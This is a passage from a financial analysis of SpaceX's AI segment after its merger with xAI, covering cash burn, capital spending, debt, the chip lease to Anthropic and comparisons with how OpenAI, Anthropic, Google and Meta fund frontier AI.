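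The timing of customer payments made little difference to the cash burn in the first half of 2026. The amount that customers of all three segments had prepaid rose by $2.2 billion, from $12.1 billion to $14.3 billion, but the amount that customers owed SpaceX for services it had already provided rose by almost as much, $2.0 billion. To bring the AI segment's third-quarter burn back to its average 2025 level, customers would have had to prepay an extra $7 billion to $10 billion in those three months.

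The change in SpaceX's cash balance that quarter is a poor measure of its burn. Its cash fell by $42 billion, from $93.5 billion to $51.3 billion, more than twice its total capex. Most of the drop beyond capex must have gone to other things, such as marketable securities, acquisitions or debt repayments. At the AI segment's estimated burn rate, $51.3 billion would last between 11 and 15 months.

### Forecasts of further spending

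Analysts sharply raised their forecasts of SpaceX's earnings and capex after the second-quarter results, according to Patra and Kapadia (2026) in *SpaceX postQ*. By October, they expected capex of about $70 billion in 2026 and $197 billion in 2028, according to figures Gerut cited. The 2026 forecast implies about $22 billion in the last quarter. Gerut also reported that analysts expected SpaceX's debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The $50.7 billion matches SpaceX's total liabilities at the end of 2025, which include unpaid bills and customers' prepayments, so actual borrowing was much lower.

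The Information reported on 5 June that Goldman Sachs had made a similar forecast before the share sale, projecting a cash burn of $350 billion through 2030. If that covers the five years from 2026, it averages $5.8 billion a month for all of SpaceX. The company burned $4.2 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so Goldman was assuming that spending would keep growing faster than earnings for some time.

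Goldman was helping to sell the shares, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much money SpaceX would need. But it may have been too optimistic about growth, which would also raise its estimate of spending, since SpaceX would have to build more to meet the demand. SpaceX can cut this spending if demand falls short, so $350 billion is best read as the cost of an ambitious plan.

The June share sale, the bonds and the $40 billion chip loan total about $131 billion after subtracting the bridge loan SpaceX repaid, a little over a third of the projected burn. SpaceX would have to raise the rest from investors and lenders, who were becoming more cautious. In October, negotiations over the price of the chip loan reopened because credit markets were volatile, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). EconoTimes also cited a Semafor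 report that lenders could expect yields of 7.75 percent on the debt backed by chips and 8.3 percent on its riskiest part. SpaceX paid an average of 5.9 percent on its bonds in June. At 7.75 percent, interest on $40 billion would cost about $260 million a month.

SpaceX's share price is harder to interpret. The shares fell 13.6 percent the day after the company's second-quarter results, to $108, well below the listing price of $135. They later recovered to about $146, judging by Gerut's estimate of the cost of Musk's plan, announced on 19 October, to give a share to every child in America. The shares fell 2.2 percent between 10 and 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026), but that move is too small to infer much about xAI.

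The August results also allowed some pre-listing shareholders to start selling their shares (Fortune, 2026). xAI's former investors could therefore begin to cash out about six months after the merger. Giving them that exit may have been part of the merger's purpose.

### Doubts about demand

SpaceX's largest known computing customers are AI companies. Craig Moffett of MoffettNathanson argued in an October interview with the technology writer Ben Thompson that businesses outside technology will eventually have to pay for the AI boom. EconoTimes, which reported the interview, noted that SpaceX doesn't identify its customers' industries in its filing or say how much of its AI revenue comes from outside technology.

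If Moffett is right, SpaceX's chip rental income depends on whether Anthropic and Google can keep selling AI to other businesses. Weak demand would affect SpaceX quickly, since both companies can cancel with three months' notice. In the third quarter, losing Anthropic's estimated $3.75 billion would have reduced the AI segment's adjusted EBITDA to between minus $1.2 billion and $2.4 billion, unless SpaceX had found another customer for the chips.

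The research firm Gartner is also pessimistic. It estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030, compared with at most $3.6 trillion of AI-related revenue, according to EconoTimes. These estimates cover the whole industry, and a company with chips already running could do better than average. Musk was far more optimistic about SpaceX, telling analysts in August that its annual revenue would reach $1 trillion by 2030. At its third-quarter rate, SpaceX was bringing in $58 billion a year.

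### The possible merger with Tesla

Musk might combine SpaceX with Tesla before then. SpaceX said in its October filing that it was evaluating a combination, but warned that the talks might not continue or lead to an agreement. Musk backed the idea when SpaceX announced its results.

The merger talks with Tesla are weak evidence that SpaceX was short of money. SpaceX had just raised over $100 billion without Tesla, and the two companies also have practical reasons to combine, including their joint work on chips. But if xAI merged into SpaceX to gain a richer owner, a merger with Tesla could give it a still richer one, and lenders could then consider Tesla's earnings as well as Starlink's.

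A Tesla merger might produce better evidence of motive than the xAI merger did, because both companies now have public shareholders and would have to disclose much more.

### Could xAI have rented out its chips without SpaceX?

The lease to Anthropic can support opposite conclusions about the merger. SpaceX may have given xAI the time it needed for its data centers to start making money, or xAI may already have had everything it needed to earn that money, in which case it could have stayed independent.

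xAI had planned and installed most of the necessary chips before the merger or within weeks of it. By the end of March 2026, it had about 1 gigawatt in operation, and Anthropic signed its contract five weeks later. The $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay was slightly more than the AI segment's average burn in 2025, before interest. If xAI had kept spending at its 2025 average, this one contract would have come close to ending its need for new money.

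At the faster burn rate of early 2026, the contract would have helped much less. Anthropic's payments, which started slowly, would have made xAI's $20 billion last until early October instead of August. xAI would still have needed another large funding round in 2026, though it could have shown investors a contract worth $15 billion a year.

An independent xAI might also have struggled to get the contract. Anthropic would have been relying on a competitor with expensive debts, whose lenders had claims on some of its assets. SpaceX was a financially stronger supplier. But Anthropic might have signed with xAI anyway, because AI companies were short of computing power and its risk was limited by the right to leave on 90 days' notice.

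xAI's investors might have been a bigger obstacle. They had just valued it at $230 billion, mostly in the hope that Grok would catch up with its rivals, and renting its chips to one of those rivals would have made that harder to believe. Gartner expects more than 80 percent of "neocloud" providers, companies whose main business is renting out AI computing, to lose their independence by 2030. If that forecast is right, xAI could have become a landlord by itself and still ended up with a larger owner.

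SpaceX's AI segment spent $32.3 billion on capex from April to September 2026, far more than xAI had raised in its January round. An independent xAI could have rented out its existing chips, but it would have struggled badly to keep building at that speed. A financial motive for the merger therefore makes more sense as a wish to expand than as a need to keep xAI alive.

Musk agreed to the merger three months before SpaceX signed the Anthropic contract, and it is unclear whether he expected the contract at the time. If he did, he had less reason to fear that xAI would run out of money; otherwise, xAI's finances looked worse to him in January than they do in hindsight.

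The AI segment spent $52.7 billion on capex from the start of 2025 to September 2026, and its data centers have not yet earned back their cost. At its estimated third-quarter earnings, some of which come from Cursor and X, the segment would need roughly two to five years to recover that money, before interest and with no further capex. SpaceX expects its servers to last five to six years, but the contracts with Anthropic and Google end in mid-2029 even if neither customer leaves early.

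## How other frontier AI companies pay for their spending

In 2025 xAI and X spent about $5.40 for every dollar of revenue, including the cost of new equipment. Operating costs at OpenAI and Anthropic were less than $3 per dollar of revenue. xAI's multibillion-dollar losses were not unusual, since OpenAI spent far more in total and Anthropic made a larger operating loss. But xAI earned unusually little from AI, and it bought most of its computing power while its closest rivals rented theirs. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic, which has no parent company, took in more cash than it spent.

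### Five companies on the same measures

Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capex, so a negative figure means that the company burned cash.

OpenAI is private, but according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public and the *Financial Times* verified them. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives the main figures from Anthropic's 2025 results, which Reuters reported from a draft prospectus. Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 comes from its public prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (Caijing, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue for both Anthropic and Google. The 2025 figures for Google's parent, Alphabet, and for Meta come from their annual results.

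| $ billion | Period | Revenue | Operating result | Free cash flow | Capex | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI and X | 2025 | 3.2 | −6.4 | −14.0 | 12.7 | Audited; cash flow estimated |
| xAI, X and Cursor | Jul–Sep 2026 | 7.6 | +0.2 to +1.0 | −10.3 to −13.9 | 16.4 | Company-stated; operating result and cash flow estimated |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 13.1 | −20.9 | – | – | Reported from leaked audited accounts |
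| Anthropic | 2025 | 4.6 | −8.1 | – | – | Reported from a draft prospectus |
| Anthropic | Jan–Jun 2026 | 16.3 | −0.7 | +3.4 | 0.5 | Company-stated |
| Anthropic | Jul–Sep 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | – | – | Company-stated |
| Google (Alphabet) | 2025 | 402.8 | +129.0 | +73.3 | 91.4 | Audited |
| Google (Alphabet) | Jul–Sep 2026 | 127.6 | – | – | – | Company-stated |
| Meta | 2025 | 201.0 | +83.3 | +43.6 | 72.2 | Audited |

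The operating loss is the closest available guide to OpenAI's and Anthropic's cash burn in 2025. Both companies rent most of their computing power, so its cost appears immediately in their operating expenses. The operating loss probably overstates their cash burn somewhat, because it includes share-based pay, which uses no cash.

Net losses would be a misleading measure of cash spending here. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares. When the company's value rises, the notes cost its existing owners more, and accountants record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

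Google's and Meta's figures cover their whole businesses, including search and social networks, and much of Google's capital spending serves its cloud customers. The figures therefore indicate how much each company can afford to spend, but they don't isolate its spending on frontier AI.

### What investors charge for their money

A company that sells new shares gives up a stake equal to the money raised divided by the company's value afterward. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*), so its new investors received 6.7 percent of the company. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March and was valued at $852 billion afterward (Your AI Reference, 2026), so it gave up 14.3 percent.

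xAI gave up about 9 percent in January for much less money. If Anthropic had raised its $65 billion at xAI's valuation of $230 billion, it would have had to give up 28 percent. Selling shares is therefore cheap for companies that investors expect to win and very expensive for the rest, which need the money more. A company never has to repay its shareholders, but it does have to persuade new ones every time it runs low.

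A company can sell shares without its founders losing control. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special share that gives the company's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, regardless of how much stock they own. Musk has a similar arrangement at SpaceX, so he did not need a merger to raise money without giving up control of xAI.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

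Chip makers and cloud companies have an incentive to fund AI companies because much of the money comes back to them as sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. They also supply its computing power, buy its models and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI has long had a similar relationship with Microsoft, which received close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025.

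An AI company that takes this money gives up some of its independence. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn its plans from its orders. The suppliers could also make it harder for Anthropic to sell its models, since nearly half of its revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces. They have less formal power than their investments suggest, because Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

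Supplier investment can also make demand look stronger than it is. If a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI company that spends it all on renting the cloud company's chips, the cloud company gets the money back as revenue and keeps its shares, but the AI company hasn't sold anything more to anyone. AMD, a chip maker, has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply computing capacity expected to be worth more than $20 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). AMD could therefore fund up to a quarter of Anthropic's purchase.

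Circular deals are most worrying when an AI company has few other sources of money. Anthropic's business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in the first half of 2026, so it no longer relied on its suppliers' investments to pay them. But some of its customers are the same cloud companies that supply and invest in it, and two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

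### Renting chips instead of buying them

Anthropic spent $482 million on capex in the first half of 2026, about half what xAI and X spent in an average month of 2025. Its compute bill for the same six months was $8.9 billion, but nearly all of that went to companies that had already bought the chips.

A company that rents chips can pay for them out of the revenue they generate, instead of having to find the money for several years of computing costs upfront. Renting therefore lowers cash burn during fast growth, but it does not make the chips cheaper, because their owner has to recover its own financing costs and usually wants a profit.

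Anthropic's compute bill rose to about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, including $5 billion for short-term compute, according to Caijing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, which can reach $3.75 billion a quarter under the first contract, may be a large part of that $5 billion, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

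AI companies can instead promise suppliers money years in advance. Anthropic's spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, had reached about $895 billion by the time it updated its prospectus in November. The September draft listed at least $518 billion for infrastructure, about 80 percent of which Anthropic had to pay however much capacity it used. Spread evenly over ten years, $895 billion would be almost $90 billion a year, compared with third-quarter revenue equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic's accounts don't count these contracts as debt, but most would be just as hard to escape if revenue fell short.

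Anthropic is also moving closer to xAI's approach. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and buildings, while Anthropic leases or buys the chips. Tully puts the chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data center's cost. If Anthropic buys many of the chips, its capex will rise sharply and its free cash flow will fall, even if computing becomes cheaper in the long run.

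### Profitable parents and lenders

Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses. After capital expenditures, Google had $73.3 billion left in 2025, enough to cover the AI segment's burn that year five times, and Meta had enough to cover it three times. Neither had to convince outside investors before ordering chips. Their shareholders still bear the cost, because the companies could have paid that money out or put it into other projects, and shareholders who object can sell. Google still announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

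Unlike the other parent companies, SpaceX had no surplus to give xAI, but it could raise outside money more easily than xAI could. It has also faced pressure from shareholders since it listed, including a sharp fall in its share price after the August results.

Debt doesn't dilute the owners, but the payments fall due whether or not the chips earn anything. Lenders therefore charge high interest rates to companies without steady earnings, and xAI paid 12.5 percent. A company that rents its chips can avoid some of this burden by letting its supplier borrow. Broadcom, which supplies chips to Anthropic, has sought $60 billion of debt to fund them, according to Dina. Anthropic has about $161 billion of obligations under equipment leases tied to Broadcom, and neither side can cancel the leases unless the other defaults. Broadcom's lenders are relying on Anthropic's future revenue, much as SpaceX's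 lenders rely on Starlink's.

Before the merger, xAI used almost every source of funding except a profitable parent. It sold shares, borrowed at high rates, leased chips from Valor and took money from Nvidia, its main chip supplier. It rented some computing power but put most of its money into its own equipment and data centers, which required the most cash up front. Anthropic let much richer companies pay those upfront costs until it had the revenue to pay the companies.

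The merger gave xAI cheaper debt and a much larger group of shareholders to raise money from, but it didn't change xAI's decision to build its own data centers. Within three months of the merger, SpaceX was renting out computing from those data centers. By October, Anthropic had agreed to deals for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX computing through 2029, according to Forlini. SpaceX now raises money partly to buy chips that Anthropic would otherwise have to finance itself.

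### Whether xAI spent too much or earned too little

The next table divides each company's costs by its revenue. Operating costs include depreciation, and cash spending includes capex instead.

| Spending per dollar of revenue | Operating costs | Cash spending, including capex |
|---|---|---|
| xAI and X, 2025 | $2.99 | $5.36 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $2.60 | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.75 | – |
| Google, 2025 | $0.68 | $0.82 |
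| Meta, 2025 | $0.59 | $0.78 |
| xAI, X and Cursor, Jul–Sep 2026 | $0.87 to $0.98 | $2.36 to $2.84 |
| Anthropic, Jan–Jun 2026 | $1.04 | $0.79 |
| Anthropic, Jul–Sep 2026 | $1.03 | – |

Judged by operating costs, xAI and X were only slightly worse off in 2025 than OpenAI and Anthropic. But most of xAI and X's combined revenue came from X's advertising and subscriptions. By a rough estimate, xAI alone burned $15.9 billion that year. Its AI revenue was between $0.3 billion and $0.5 billion, which would mean it burned more than $30 for each dollar it earned from AI.

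Anthropic is the best company to compare with xAI, since the two competed for similar customers and neither had a wealthy parent company. Excluding X, xAI spent about $3.7 billion more than Anthropic in 2025 and earned about $4.2 billion less. Higher spending and lower revenue therefore contributed about equally to xAI's larger shortfall.

xAI's low revenue was a more serious problem than its extra spending. Much of that spending bought chips and power plants that it could use for years, whereas Anthropic got no lasting assets for the rent it paid. If depreciation is counted instead of capital spending, xAI and X lost $6.4 billion and Anthropic lost $8.1 billion. xAI could also have spent less by renting more or building more slowly, but it had no comparable way to increase its revenue by several billion dollars.

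In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of about $2.1 billion, a little over twice the combined revenue of xAI and X. In the first quarter of 2026, it had $4.7 billion, almost six times their combined revenue for that quarter. Axios attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. xAI had a much bigger audience through X, but most of those people paid nothing for Grok.

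With Anthropic's revenue, the AI segment would have burned about $4.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 instead of $8.3 billion, not counting the cost of serving the extra customers. Investors would probably also have given xAI more money on better terms.

### What a frontier model costs

The cost of training a model is a small part of what frontier AI companies spend, though it is often what people have in mind when they say that only giants can afford frontier AI. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), according to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

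A rough calculation turns 10^26 operations into dollars. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision companies commonly use for training. In practice it might manage 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. The training run then needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, the work would cost about $140 million. xAI and X burned that much cash every four days in 2025. The first Colossus cluster, with about 100,000 H100s, could do the work in a month. All the chips xAI had installed by March 2026 could in principle do it in under four days, even if they were no faster per watt than H100s.

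xAI may have used more than 10^26 operations for its largest Grok models, especially if its algorithms were less efficient than Anthropic's. At five times as many, the cost would still be only $700 million, about 5 percent of what xAI and X burned in 2025.

Research costs much more than the final training run. Before that run, a company tests many ideas on smaller models, discards most of them and repeats runs that fail. Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). That is at least $4.4 billion, enough for more than 30 final runs at $140 million each. This research produces the better algorithms that make the final run cheap, so Kaplan's figures do not mean that a company could reach the frontier for $140 million. Kaplan still calls compute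 "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Anthropic spends less on serving customers than on research. Serving customers took under a third of its compute bill, or less than $3 billion, while revenue was $16.3 billion. That left a lot of money for research and staff. xAI had few paying users, so it had to fund the same kind of research without that income.

Building capacity ahead of demand can be an AI company's largest cost. At xAI this cost was capital expenditure, while at Anthropic it is mainly commitments to pay for capacity in later years. It is also the easiest cost to adjust before a company commits to it, because nobody needs a gigawatt of chips to train one model. A company builds that much when it expects many more customers or wants to run more experiments than its rivals.

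### Whether an independent company can afford the frontier

Martin Peers argues that AI founders have to compete with companies that make big profits from advertising. His argument could be extended to suggest that xAI had to merge because no independent company can afford frontier AI.

Anthropic's results since then contradict that claim. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Williams (2026) in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. On those figures, it had used about $10 billion of its investors' money since its founding in 2021, less than xAI and X burned in 2025 alone.

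Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but it would have made about $1.4 billion without a non-cash charge of almost $2 billion for matching employees' donations. The slowdown in its growth matters more. Revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144 percent the quarter before, and price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Williams calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. If it doesn't, Anthropic may be able to afford frontier development for only a few years.

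Continued fundraising across the industry supports a weaker version of the claim. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, when its business was already producing cash, and another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If OpenAI, Google and SpaceX are also raising tens of billions, a company that spends only its current revenue may soon have fewer chips than they do. But these sums also reflect how willing investors were to buy. Companies often raise money when it is cheap, not only when they need it, and much of what Anthropic had raised was still in the bank at the end of September.

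The claim also depends on what "independent" means. Anthropic's founders control it, but its suppliers own part of it, distribute its models and have borrowed to build its data centers. An AI company with no help from a cloud company or chip maker would probably find frontier development much harder to afford. OpenAI also had such help, and Anthropic has shown that a company can get it without becoming a subsidiary.

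Little of this was visible when Musk agreed to the merger. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned only 67 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, according to Tully, and it also had to pay its staff. OpenAI had just had an operating loss of almost $21 billion in a year. In January 2026 it was reasonable to expect every independent frontier company to depend on investors for years, and the companies with the most revenue seemed likely to get most of the investment.
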